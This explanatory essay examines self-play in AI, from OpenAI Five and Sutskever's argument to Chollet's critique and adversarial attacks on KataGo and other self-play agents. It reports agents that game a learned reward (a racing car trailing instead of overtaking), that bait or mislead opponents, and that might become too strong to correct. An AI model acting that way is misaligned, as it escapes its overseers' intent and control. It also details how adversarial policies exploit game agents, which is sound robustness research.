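The last result is the most striking because hiders build shelters in hide-and-seek, yet hundreds of millions of games did not help the agents build one when the task changed slightly. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were "entangled", so further training couldn't easily separate the part useful for the new task. They think the agents did better on the other tasks by reusing ways of representing the world rather than whole skills.

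They also tested agents from different stages of hide-and-seek training. Later agents did better on the tasks that required memory and navigation, but not on the two that involved building with boxes. Progress at hide-and-seek therefore did not reliably predict how well the agents would handle objects in general. Transfer should have been relatively easy, since the new tasks had the same physics, objects and controls as the game. The researchers hoped that training in more varied environments would produce skills that transferred better.

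### Chollet's objection

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, makes an influential objection to treating results like this as progress toward general AI, and uses OpenAI Five as an example. Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can raise it by building in knowledge of the task or supplying more experience of it, without making the system better at dealing with anything new. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets.

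He argues against inferring general ability from success at games. A person needs planning, memory and the ability to learn to become good at chess, so we can reasonably take a strong human player to be intelligent. A machine may play well through a shortcut that doesn't involve those abilities. A chess program beat the world champion in 1997, and the work led to little beyond programs for similar games.

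To show how far experience alone could go, Chollet imagined a program that stores every situation it meets along with a good action. In a new situation, it repeats the action stored for the most similar one. With unlimited data, such a program could master any video game while hardly generalizing at all. He thought the neural networks of the time were conceptually similar. They could handle new cases of a familiar kind, which he called local generalization. A system with broad generalization, such as a robot that can make coffee in a kitchen it has never entered, could handle situations its developers had not foreseen.

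The comparison with stored situations goes too far as a description of OpenAI Five. The program played 45,000 years of Dota, but its 17 heroes can form two teams in 4,900,896 ways. That leaves about 80 hours of play, or roughly 100 games, per pairing. Each game involves some 20,000 decisions, and the network had only 159 million parameters to store what it learned. It must have found patterns that held across many teams and situations. Chollet also wrote that ordinary players had found ways to beat it reliably within days, but at most one team out of more than 3,000 did so.

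These corrections don't affect his main point, because all those patterns were still about Dota. The heroes' trouble with invisible opponents in the Arena and the slow progress with 25 heroes are what you would expect from a system that generalizes mostly locally.

The best reply is that a general method doesn't have to produce a general agent. If developers can reach superhuman skill at any task they can simulate, they can train a separate system for each task, and together those systems might do a great deal of valuable work. Chollet accepted that training on large amounts of experience is a reasonable strategy if the goal is skill at one task, but he questioned whether enough experience is available for the tasks people care about most. He gave the example of driving, where even 30 million recorded situations had not been enough to teach a network by imitation. A good simulator could supply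 the missing experience for some tasks, but there will be others that nobody can simulate well enough.

A more ambitious reply is that a wide enough range of training tasks could reward the ability to learn. Chollet's own account of evolution gives this some support. He pointed out that human abilities developed to solve a limited set of problems, yet people can play the piano and do algebra. He attributed this to evolutionary pressure to be adaptable. A training environment that kept changing might have a similar effect. OpenAI Five faced little such pressure, because it played with the same map and nearly the same rules in almost every game.

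Researchers still disagree about whether Chollet is right to define intelligence as efficient learning. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is only that. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) welcomes the shift of attention from what a system can do to how it learns. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the puzzles Chollet designed to test his definition may only measure how good a system is at that kind of puzzle. But his criticism of the Dota result doesn't depend on his definition, because a win rate in one game can't show how well a system would do at anything else, however we define intelligence.

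Sutskever had hoped that self-play would teach robots widely useful skills, but he has since become more doubtful. In November 2025, he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that self-play between competing agents, at least as researchers had done it, was "too narrow". He thought it was good only for skills such as negotiation, conflict and strategy. The wrestler's balance fits this view, since opponents had tested that skill in every bout. Self-play does much less to teach an agent things that would never help it against an opponent.

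## What is the argument that self-play will be central to powerful AI?

The argument is that AI agents competing with one another could supply the training data and problems that human designers now have to provide, and might keep improving until they were generally intelligent. Sutskever gave the fullest version in *OpenAI Meta-Learning and Self-Play*, a lecture at MIT in February 2018. OpenAI Five did not exist yet, so his Dota evidence came from the one-on-one bot.

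Sutskever already held this view before the bot played well. On June 12, 2017, he emailed an update to Elon Musk, then co-chair of OpenAI, with a section headed "Self play as a key path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence). OpenAI (2024) published the email during a legal dispute with Musk. When Sutskever wrote it, the bot had only just beaten a tester who ranked above about 15% of players, yet he predicted that OpenAI would solve the one-on-one game within a month. It took two months, but the forecast was still good, and the success is stronger evidence for his view because he predicted it rather than explaining it afterwards.

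He did not number his steps, but the argument in the lecture runs roughly like this:

1. Computing power is getting cheaper quickly, while good training data remain hard to get. Self-play turns computing power into data.
2. An agent in self-play always has an opponent about as good as itself, so the difficulty is always right for learning.
3. The agents create problems for one another. Even a simple environment can therefore demand more and more complex behavior, with no known limit.
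4. Human brains grew quickly over the past two million years because our ancestors' main problem became dealing with other humans.
5. A society of artificial agents would face the same pressure, and would develop language, negotiation, trade and politics.
6. The Dota bot went from random play to world-champion level in about five months.

The conclusion is that fully general intelligence could plausibly emerge in a society of agents, and that their competence will rise very fast if they improve as the Dota agents did.

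The Dota work supports the claims about data and matched opponents well, and partly supports the claim about speed. The claims about brains and societies rest on an analogy with human evolution.

### Turning computing power into data

OpenAI Five was later a large-scale example of what Sutskever meant by turning compute into data. It generated about 90 times as much play as there was in OpenAI's library of expert human games.

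In his 2017 email, Sutskever wrote that self-play gets "something out of nothing", because the rules of a game can be simple while the best strategy is immensely complex. The rules already determine which strategies are best, and playing many games is a way to discover them. But self-play only produces data about the world the programmers have built. A billion games of Dota contain no information about medicine, because the rules of Dota contain none. Self-play can therefore replace human data only if programmers build a world that contains what the AI needs to learn about.

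Someone in the MIT audience asked whether agents would need a very accurate simulation of the physical world. Sutskever answered that "we'd be in trouble" if they did, but that he was very certain they would not. He thought agents could learn to solve problems, negotiate and persist in a simulation that got much of the physics wrong. Outside it, they would have to start over to some extent, like a graduate in a first job, so they would need to keep learning. His answer assumes that general skills learned in an inaccurate simulation would still be useful in the real world. OpenAI's tests of hide-and-seek agents the following year only weakly support that assumption, because the agents' training barely helped them with new tasks in the same simulated world.

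The matched opponent matters because an agent learns little from games it always wins or always loses. If the result is the only feedback and both sides have an even chance of winning, each game provides one bit of information, the highest possible average for a game that ends in a win or a loss. If one side wins 99% of the time, the average drops to about 0.08 bits, so the agents need about twelve games to get as much information as one even game provides.

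However, playing an equal opponent does not guarantee that an agent learns something useful. OpenAI Five's heroes played against copies that also avoided the monster Roshan, so their even games did not teach them to kill it. The win rate also stays at 50% whether both players are improving or neither is.

### Is there a limit to what competition can teach?

Sutskever made the boldest version of the claim about complexity in a 2017 email. He wrote that a group of children find one another's company challenging, and that a group of superintelligences would too. He concluded that the "solution" to self-play is to become more and more intelligent, "without bound". His abstract for *Meta Learning and Self Play*, an undated talk, is more careful and mentions only "a potentially indefinite incentive for improvement".

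Self-play gives an agent an incentive to improve but does not guarantee that it will. In tic-tac-toe, even the incentive disappears once both players are perfect, because every game is then a draw. Harder games leave far more room for improvement, but an agent may get stuck long before it plays perfectly if trial and error is unlikely to find a better strategy.

The improvement may also have little to do with intelligence. In the lecture, Sutskever showed a film of an iguana escaping from snakes as an example of an arms race that could push both sides to develop "potentially without bound". But races between predators and prey have mostly produced traits such as speed, camouflage and venom. He also showed work from 1994 by Karl Sims, whose simulated creatures competed for a green cube and evolved new bodies and behavior that made them better at getting it. Competition selects for whatever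 wins, which will be general intelligence only if the environment has no easier way to win.

The Dota results show that the limit in that game is above the level of the best human players. Rerun, the system OpenAI trained after the match with OG, was still improving when OpenAI stopped training it. Dota is a poor example of a simple environment, though, because Valve had spent years adding heroes, items and rules. The sumo wrestlers fit the claim better. They had only a ring and a reward for pushing the opponent out of it, and according to Hart, Sutskever thought they had discovered "a legitimate martial art", although they learned nothing besides wrestling.

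### The comparison with human evolution

Sutskever said the account of the human brain was his own theory. He suggested that at some point our ancestors' survival came to depend less on tigers and lions than on their standing in the tribe. When your main problem is other creatures with large brains, a slightly larger brain helps. It also makes life harder for everyone else, so the pressure continues. In this theory, the tribe provides an automatic curriculum, as the opponent does in self-play.

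As evidence, he mentioned that at least one scientific paper had found that apes and some social birds behave similarly, although their lineages separated very long ago and their brains are structured quite differently. If that is right, social life can favor intelligence in more than one kind of brain, which gives some reason to hope that the process can be repeated with neural networks.

Biologists disagree about how much of human brain growth social competition explains. A few months after the lecture, Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner published *Inference of Ecological and Social Drivers of Human Brain-Size Evolution* (2018), which used a mathematical model to estimate what mix of challenges would produce a brain and body of human size. The best fit was about 60% ecological challenges, such as finding food, 30% cooperation and 10% competition between groups. Competition between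 individuals, the part closest to Sutskever's theory, seemed unimportant. This result depends heavily on the model's assumptions, so it doesn't refute Sutskever, but it does show that the explanation he built on is contested.

Even if he was right about the cause, the comparison leaves out a lot. Baboons and hyenas also live in groups where rank matters, but they have not developed language. Our ancestors also entered the supposed race with ape brains, which hundreds of millions of years of evolution had already fitted to a complicated physical world, while a network in self-play starts with random weights.

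Sutskever expected a successful society of agents to have language, theory of mind (an understanding of what others believe and want), trade, an economy, politics and a justice system. When an audience member asked about cooperation, he predicted that it would emerge "whether we like it or not", because it would be the winning strategy in any sufficiently open-ended game.

The Dota work provides almost no evidence for this. The one-on-one bot had nobody to cooperate with, and OpenAI Five's heroes ended up sharing all their rewards, so they had no separate interests to reconcile. OpenAI had a separate project in which agents were supposed to develop a language, and in the June 2017 email, Sutskever described its progress as agents "doing 'stuff'". Agents that invented their own language would still have to learn English, presumably from people or from human text, before they could tell anyone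 what they had worked out.

### Five months from random play to champion level

Sutskever attributed the bot's rapid rise to self-play turning compute into data. The timeline that OpenAI published in August 2017 supports the five months but complicates the explanation:

| Date in 2017 | Result | Share of players rated below the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | An agent learns to fight a hard-coded opponent | Not applicable |
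| May 8 | A tester reports that he is improving faster than the bot | About 15% |
| Early June | The bot beats that tester | About 15% |
| June 30 | It wins most games against a better tester | 58% |
| July 8 | It barely gets its first win against a semi-professional | 99.99% |
| August 7 | It beats three professionals or former professionals | Not given |

The bot's progress over these five months came from engineering as well as self-play. In its post, OpenAI credits improvements in "every part of the system", including new features, better algorithms and more computing power. Its graph of the bot's rating shows the best version it had at each date, and OpenAI concluded from the graph that the team had improved the bot exponentially. The engineers also coached the bot by hand in places. So we can't tell from this period how fast self-play works by itself.

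Rerun is better evidence, although it came more than a year after the lecture. Its design was settled before training began, and it needed only 42 days of self-play to surpass the version that beat OG.

The timeline also suggests that people might get little warning before a self-play system becomes highly capable. Someone who checked on the project in June would have seen a mediocre player. It took four months to produce a bot slightly better than the average player, then less than six more weeks to produce one that beat professionals.

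Sutskever drew the conclusion about sudden gains in what he called a "speculative digression". He said it would follow if a society of agents is a plausible place for general intelligence to emerge, and if the experience with the Dota bot carries over "once all the details are right". The second condition is doubtful for a reason he didn't discuss. A game of Dota ends with a clear result after about 45 minutes, and a one-on-one game is usually much shorter. A language or a justice system might take many simulated lifetimes to benefit the agents who develop it. If so, the same amount of computing would give them far fewer results to learn from.

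In July 2017, he wrote to Musk and Greg Brockman that in as little as four years, an overnight experiment might use enough computing power for "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", given the right algorithm. He expected that finding the algorithm would take two to four more years of experiments in "a competitive multiagent simulation", which adds up to a date between 2023 and 2025. In the same email, he predicted that within three years robotics would be "completely solved" and convincing chatbots would exist. Robotics was not solved in that time. Convincing chatbots arrived a little later than he predicted, but they came from models trained on human text.

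He half expected this too. At the end of the MIT lecture, when someone complained that language models were abysmal, he replied that simply training bigger and deeper ones would go "surprisingly far". That passing answer proved more accurate about the next few years than what he had said about self-play.

### Useful work and the choice of goals

Sutskever acknowledged the biggest gap in the argument, which is that self-play teaches agents to beat one another rather than to do work that people want done. He said "the biggest open question with this research" was how to get agents trained in their own world to solve useful tasks that people set from outside it. He also admitted that it is hard to control which skills self-play will teach.

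His reply about school and work covers only the case where an agent lacks the skills for a useful task, which further training could supply. An agent might also have the skills and use them for something else. Earlier in the lecture, he had remarked that the only true reward in life is existence or nonexistence, and that everything else follows from it. If a society of agents worked like that, they would learn to want whatever had helped their predecessors survive, which might not include doing what people ask.

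He did raise this as an issue of alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. He thought it more likely than not that the agents OpenAI trained would eventually be "dramatically smarter than us", so people would need a way to give them goals. His example was a method from OpenAI's safety team in which a person watches two short clips of an agent's behavior and clicks on the better one. The software fits a reward function to the clicks, and the agent trains on that reward. A simulated leg learned to do a backflip from about 500 clicks. In a racing game, a car trained with the same method learned to stay just behind another car instead of overtaking it, which would be the usual goal.

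These demonstrations show convincingly that people can specify a goal they would struggle to write as a formula. But the leg had no prior aims and no reason to mislead the person clicking. A society of competing agents would have practiced misleading others. Even the one-on-one bot learned to bait its copies, just to gain an advantage in the opening fight.

The prospect of sudden gains makes this worse, because a system could go from too weak to cause trouble to too strong for developers to correct in only weeks. Sutskever did not state this explicitly. He ended by calling alignment a technical problem that "has to be solved" and choosing the right goals a very challenging political problem.

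### Other versions of the argument

Several other researchers have argued that AI needs a source of new challenges that doesn't depend on human designers. They disagree about whether the source should be an opponent.

Joel Leibo, Edward Hughes, Marc Lanctot and Thore Graepel of DeepMind make the argument closest to Sutskever's in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (2019). They observe that even a perfect learning algorithm can learn only what there is to learn in its environment, and that researchers have trouble inventing enough good environments. They propose that agents can provide challenges for one another, because solving one social problem often creates the next. They call the resulting sequence of challenges an autocurriculum.

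Leibo and colleagues give cooperation a bigger role than self-play in a zero-sum game can. Suppose a group of agents shares a fishing ground, and each does best by taking more than its share. The group can solve this by punishing agents that take too much, but punishing takes effort, so each agent would prefer to leave it to the others. Solving that problem requires a further arrangement, and a chain of such problems could lead to something like institutions. Leibo and colleagues count self-play programs such as AlphaGo's successors among their examples, but their argument is about interaction between many agents, which need not be copies of each other or strict rivals. They are also more cautious than Sutskever. They think challenges become steadily more complex only under certain conditions, and that agents can also cycle through the same strategies.

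Jeff Clune, then at Uber and the University of Wyoming, goes further in *AI-GAs* (2019), short for AI-generating algorithms. He says most researchers are trying to discover the building blocks of intelligence one by one, hoping that somebody will later put them together. He proposes instead to build a system that searches for general AI by itself. It would need to learn three things that people now design by hand: the structure of the neural network, the learning algorithm, and the environments in which the agent trains. He cites evolution as proof that this can work, since a simple process without a designer eventually produced human minds. Evolution is weak evidence about the time and resources needed, however, because it used a whole planet and took billions of years.

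Self-play would be only one tool in such a system. It changes only the opponent, while Clune wants the rest of the world to change too. He and colleagues at Uber had tried this on a small scale with POET, a program that generates obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers. It keeps courses that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, and sometimes moves a walker from one course to another. Some walkers mastered courses that others could not learn by training on them directly. POET produces a curriculum automatically without using an opponent, so an automatic curriculum doesn't have to come from self-play.

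The most recent version of the argument moves even further from self-play. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argue that AI has nearly used up the high-quality human data that can improve it, and that human data can't contain discoveries no human has made. They conclude that future agents should learn mainly from experience, meaning data the agents generate by acting in an environment. They expect these agents to learn continuously over months or years, and to get rewards more from measurable effects in the world than from a person's opinion of each answer. For example, a health assistant's reward could be based on a user's resting heart rate.

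Silver and Sutton treat systems like OpenAI Five as belonging to an earlier "era of simulation". Those systems could discover knowledge for themselves, an ability the two think was lost when the field turned to imitating human text. But the systems worked on closed problems with exact rewards, and never moved on to the open-ended problems of real life. Self-play in a game is one way of getting experience, but Silver and Sutton don't think it will be enough.

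One of their main examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program for mathematics. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by humans and generated some 100 million more through reinforcement learning. This turns compute into data, as Sutskever described, but AlphaProof has no opponent. A proof checker decides whether it has succeeded. Anyone who cites AlphaProof as a success for self-play is using the term to mean learning from experience in general, and the example doesn't support the claims about matched opponents and societies.

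### Sutskever's revision

By November 2025, Sutskever had given up much of the 2018 argument. In Patel's interview with him, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said self-play had interested him because it could create models "using compute only, without data", which would be very valuable if data were the ultimate bottleneck. He still thought that human text for training would run out, but he now considered self-play in its old form too narrow.

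He still thought self-play could teach only a few skills, such as negotiation, and these overlap a good deal with what he had expected in 2018 from a society of agents. In 2018 he saw negotiation and social skills as part of the route to general intelligence, but now he named them as the limit of what self-play can teach. He did not say what had changed his mind.

Another part of the interview suggests a reason. Sutskever compared two students, one who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and one who practices for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever said current AI models are like the first student, but even more so, and generalize dramatically worse than people. He was talking about reinforcement learning on programming problems, but OpenAI Five, with 45,000 years of practice at one video game,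 is a more extreme case. If AI's main weakness is how little it learns from each experience, self-play doesn't fix that by producing unlimited experience.

But he thought self-play had found a home "in a different form", in methods where one model looks for mistakes in another's work, such as debate or a prover paired with a verifier. He conceded that these were not exactly self-play but related adversarial setups. Like self-play, they provide an opponent that gets harder to satisfy, but they can be used on any subject where a model can check the work.

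He also suggested a use for competition that doesn't appear in the 2018 lecture. He believed that models from different companies are strikingly similar because they train on the same data. If several agents work on a problem and can see what the others are doing, each has a reason to try something different. Competition would then help produce a variety of approaches, which is a much more modest benefit than unbounded intelligence.

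### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver, by contrast, has built his company around learning without human data. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* that Silver's London startup, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, the largest seed investment ever in Europe, at a valuation of $5 billion. Three of the six people it added as cofounders in September had worked with Silver on AlphaStar.

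In a joint announcement with Google Cloud (2026), the company says it wants to build a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge from its own experience, from basic motor skills to major intellectual breakthroughs, without relying on human data. It expects this system to rediscover and then go beyond humanity's greatest inventions, including language, science and mathematics. This goal is about as ambitious as Sutskever's society of agents, which was also supposed to develop language by itself.

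The company commits itself to reinforcement learning, but the announcement does not mention self-play. NVIDIA, which is helping to build the company's computing systems, opens a post with the claim that reinforcement learning agents can "convert computation into new knowledge", and describes models that learn "through simulation and experience". The claim is stronger than Sutskever's phrase about turning compute into data, because data from a simulation count as knowledge of the world only where the simulation is accurate. Silver may well use self-play for some of the training, given his history with AlphaZero, but the company has not said so.

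His coauthor Sutton has started a different company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* summarizes their view that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep learning from its own experience. They also call synthetic data "a big mistake". Silver and Sutton still agree that AI should learn from experience, but if Ineffable relies mainly on simulated worlds, their companies will be testing quite different versions of the idea.

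There is little evidence yet for either version of the argument. FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?* noted that Ineffable's training cluster had started running in June 2026 and that the company had published no papers, demonstrations or benchmark results. It put the median date for a first public result at February 2028. It considered games or other simulated environments the most likely subject, at 33%, and gave mathematics 18%. Another strong result in a game would add little to the case, because AlphaZero and OpenAI Five have already shown that a program can master a game without copying human play. A system that learned a useful skill outside its simulation, with no human examples, would be new evidence.

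## Does self-play remove a player's weaknesses?

Self-play removes the weaknesses that copies of a player can find and use, but it can leave others that people find easy to understand. The clearest example is KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, which lost 97% of its games against an opponent that amateurs can beat. Some forms of self-play are guaranteed in theory to produce a player nobody can exploit, but neither KataGo's training nor OpenAI Five's met the conditions for that guarantee.

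### Chasing the latest opponent

Rock-paper-scissors shows the problem in its simplest form. Suppose an agent always learns the best reply to its latest version. If it now plays rock, the next version plays paper, the one after that plays scissors, and the one after that plays rock again. Training seems to be going well because every version beats the one before it, but even after a million versions, the agent still loses every game to anyone who knows what it currently plays.

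In 1951, George Brown proposed a different rule, now called fictitious play, in which the agent learns the best reply to the average of all past play. Say it starts with rock, and repeats its last choice when two replies are equally good. It then plays paper 3 times, scissors 6 times, rock 9 times, paper 12 times, and so on. The runs get longer, but each makes up a smaller share of the history, so the average settles down. In this table, a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1:

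| Rounds so far | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Average gain per game for the best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.30 |
| 46 | 22% | 33% | 46% | 0.13 |
| 1,054 | 31% | 33% | 36% | 0.03 |

The average of the agent's choices approaches one third for each of the three options, a mix no opponent can exploit. But its newest choice is still just as easy to beat, so to be safe the agent has to pick at random from all its past choices.

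The agent that always plays to beat its latest version also plays each option a third of the time over the long run, but this matches the safe mixture only by coincidence. If a win with rock counted double, the safe mixture would be a quarter rock, half paper and a quarter scissors. Fictitious play would approach that mixture, while the agent that plays to beat its latest version would keep cycling evenly through all three.

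### What game theory guarantees

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. At equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors, both players choose at random, picking each option a third of the time. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who uses an equilibrium strategy will do at least as well on average against any opponent as against one who also uses an equilibrium strategy.

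The last column of the table gives the average strategy's exploitability, which is how much more an opponent can win against it with the best possible reply than against perfect play. An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero, but it is not necessarily the best choice against a weak opponent. For example, playing rock, paper and scissors one third of the time each only breaks even against someone who always plays rock.

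Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages in fictitious play approach an equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of strategies. Dota 2 comes close to fitting this description if each team counts as one player. But OpenAI Five's training differed from fictitious play in ways that matter:

- The proof requires an exact best reply in every round. Training a neural network makes small improvements to the current policy, and may never reach a very different policy that would do better.
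- The reply has to be to the average of all past play, but OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its latest version.
- Only the average is safe, and OpenAI sent the latest network to play OG.
- The proof describes what happens as the number of rounds grows without limit. Even 45,000 years of Dota covers a tiny share of the possible situations, and the network has to extrapolate to the rest.

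The last difference is probably the most serious for a large game. If a network would make a terrible move in a situation that its copies never bring about, the mistake never lowers its reward, so training provides no signal to correct it.

### Are real games like spinning tops?

Self-play might still work well if real games contained few harmful cycles. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) argues that this is roughly true among strong players. It represents all the strategies in a game as a spinning top, where height is skill and width is how many strategies of similar skill beat one another in cycles. The top is narrow at the bottom, because there are few ways to lose to everyone, and widest in the middle. It narrows again toward perfect play, where skill matters more than style.

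Czarnecki and colleagues use strange but legal strategies to prove that long cycles exist. Suppose each player spends the opening placing stones to encode an identification number. Both then look up the two numbers in a table that lists who should win, and the listed loser resigns. The table can contain any pattern of wins, including one very long cycle. In Go, the players can exchange at least 1,000 bits this way, so the game contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In ten minutes of Dota, they can exchange at least 36,000 bits. Nobody trying to win would play like this, which is why the paper places such strategies in the middle of the spinning top.

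The shape would explain why training against a pool of opponents helps. Suppose strategies fall into levels, and every strategy beats all those on lower levels. If the pool contains every strategy on one level, a new strategy that beats them all must come from a higher level. Levels near the top contain few strategies, so a small pool is enough there.

To test this, the researchers built about 1,000 players for each of several games by varying how far search programs looked ahead. They repeatedly replaced the oldest member of a pool with a player that beat the pool on average. Small pools cycled without reaching the best player, while pools above a certain size reached it in almost all of the real games.

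These were mostly small games, such as Connect Four and Go on a three-by-three board. The players were ordinary programs of varying strength and some that tried to lose. None had trained to find the faults of a particular opponent. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledged that learning systems can end up with highly exploitable strategies, and gave people's wins against OpenAI Five as an example. The best way to test whether strong self-play agents have such weaknesses is to train an opponent to look for them.

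### Beating a runner by lying down

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, started with simulated wrestlers and other agents that Bansal and colleagues had trained by self-play against old versions of their opponents. Gleave's team froze each agent, the "victim", and used PPO to train a new opponent rewarded only for beating it. This opponent, called an adversarial policy, trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the victim's training.

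In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a humanoid blocker. The adversarial blocker never stood up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner usually failed to reach the line. To find out why, the researchers tested a runner that couldn't see its opponent's position. These are the shares of games that each blocker won:

| | Normal blocker | Adversarial blocker |
|---|---|---|
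| Runner sees the blocker | 47% | 86% |
| Runner can't see the blocker | 78% | about 1% |

Seeing a normal blocker helped the runner, but seeing the adversarial one made it fail. The adversarial blocker had learned the particular movements that disrupted the runner's network. Its odd posture alone doesn't explain the failures, because a blocker that lay completely limp won less than 1% of games.

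The attack was less reliable in sumo, where a wrestler that falls over loses. One adversary learned to kneel in the center of the ring, and one victim fell over in 88% of bouts while trying to tackle it. Such adversaries did worse than normal wrestlers against two other victims.

Further training against an adversary protected the victim from that adversary, but the researchers then found another that won by physically getting in the way. None of these agents was especially skilled, so one could still hope that such weaknesses would disappear in a much stronger player.

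### The attack on KataGo

KataGo is a good test of that hope. It learns mainly by self-play in the style of AlphaZero, and was the strongest Go program available to the public. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker against it as follows:

1. The attacker started with random parameters and played a frozen copy of KataGo. It could ask KataGo's network to evaluate any position but could not see its parameters.
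2. It learned only from its own moves, because learning from KataGo's moves would have taught it to play like KataGo.
3. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. In ordinary self-play, a program assumes that its opponent thinks as it does.
4. It first faced early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win. Later, the researchers also let KataGo search further ahead.

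The first attacker won on something close to a technicality. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker had more points under the scoring rules KataGo used. The researchers wrote a rule to prevent this, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 test games.

They repeated the training against the repaired program and got a very different attacker. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically puts its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. The attacker beat the original program too, without the passing trick:

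| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. More search helped, but searching 10 million positions can take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, and few users could wait that long.

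The attacker's training took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of what KataGo's had taken. Even with that much computing, the attacker didn't become good at Go in general. Human amateurs can beat the attacker, the attacker can beat KataGo, and KataGo can beat the amateurs, as in rock-paper-scissors. Czarnecki and colleagues' account allows for some cycles like this because, outside their simplified model, a group of strong strategies only has to beat a weaker group overall. But their picture of a narrow top gives little assurance about any one program.

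People could also copy the attack. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Others have since used ring attacks to beat several other leading programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt.

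Enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019, apparently without anyone exploiting this weakness. Its developer had noticed some time before the attack that Go networks misjudge ring-shaped groups, but that knowledge did not provide a reliable way to win. The public had far longer to study KataGo than the four days OpenAI allowed in its Arena.

### Can training repair the weakness?

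KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its self-play games, 0.08% at first, from positions where a ring attack was under way. This defense worked well against the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested it and two defenses of their own against new attackers in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2025).

One defense alternated training between KataGo and its attacker for nine rounds. In each round, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker in 18% of its games and against itself in the rest, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The other defense replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighborhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can compare distant points directly. The researchers thought the reliance on small neighborhoods might be why KataGo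 misjudged large rings of stones.

| Defense | New attack | Positions the defender examined per move | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo's own training, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo's own training, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo's own training, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
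| Nine-round arms race | Ring, by the series' last attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, playing as if it could capture one back, but the rule against repeating a position forbids the recapture. Training the attacker took only 6% as much computing as training KataGo. A human expert could carry out some of the new attacks by hand.

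The defenses did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker in the table won only 4% of games when the defender examined 4,096 positions per move. Each new version in the arms race learned to beat the attacker it trained against more than 95% of the time. Training against known attacks took little computing compared with finding new ones, which took 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program safe.

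But what KataGo learned from one ring did not carry over well to other rings. The new attackers changed the size of the ring or the stones inside it. These changes make little difference to a person, who can learn the general idea and apply it to any ring.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself may be to blame, since a program that only plays its equal may never explore such positions. But Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, found the same weakness in a network that had never trained by self-play. They trained two networks on a million human games and tested them on positions from 24 games of the original attack. The convolutional network was vulnerable 70% of the time. A network that mixed convolutional and transformer layers was vulnerable 24% of the time, though a new attacker trained against it might do better.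 Large rings are probably rare in strong human games too, so a lack of examples may matter more than whether the games come from people or self-play.

KataGo has continued to change since these tests. In the notes for a May 2026 release, its developers ask volunteers for computing power because its networks are still improving. *CheatBench* (2026), which measures whether AI agents cheat, uses a later release as a Go opponent, but its games allow an agent at most eight moves and don't test for this weakness. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their attacks may win less often against current versions. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still presents the KataGo attack as a leading example of how multi-agent systems fail. It also describes a less demanding method, called MADRID, that searches for game situations in which an agent plays badly,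 without training an attacker.

### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind had tried to deal with such weaknesses during training. *AlphaStar* (2019) explains that even fictitious self-play did not produce strong enough StarCraft II players, so DeepMind used a league in which some agents trained only to expose the faults of others.

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe three kinds of agent:

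- **Main agents** tried to beat everyone. They played about 35% of their games by ordinary self-play and most of the rest against past members of the league, especially those they had trouble beating.
- **Main exploiters** looked for weaknesses in the main agents. Once they won more than 70% of their games against all of them, or ran out of time, the league saved a copy and reset them.
- **League exploiters** looked for strategies that could beat every member of the league.

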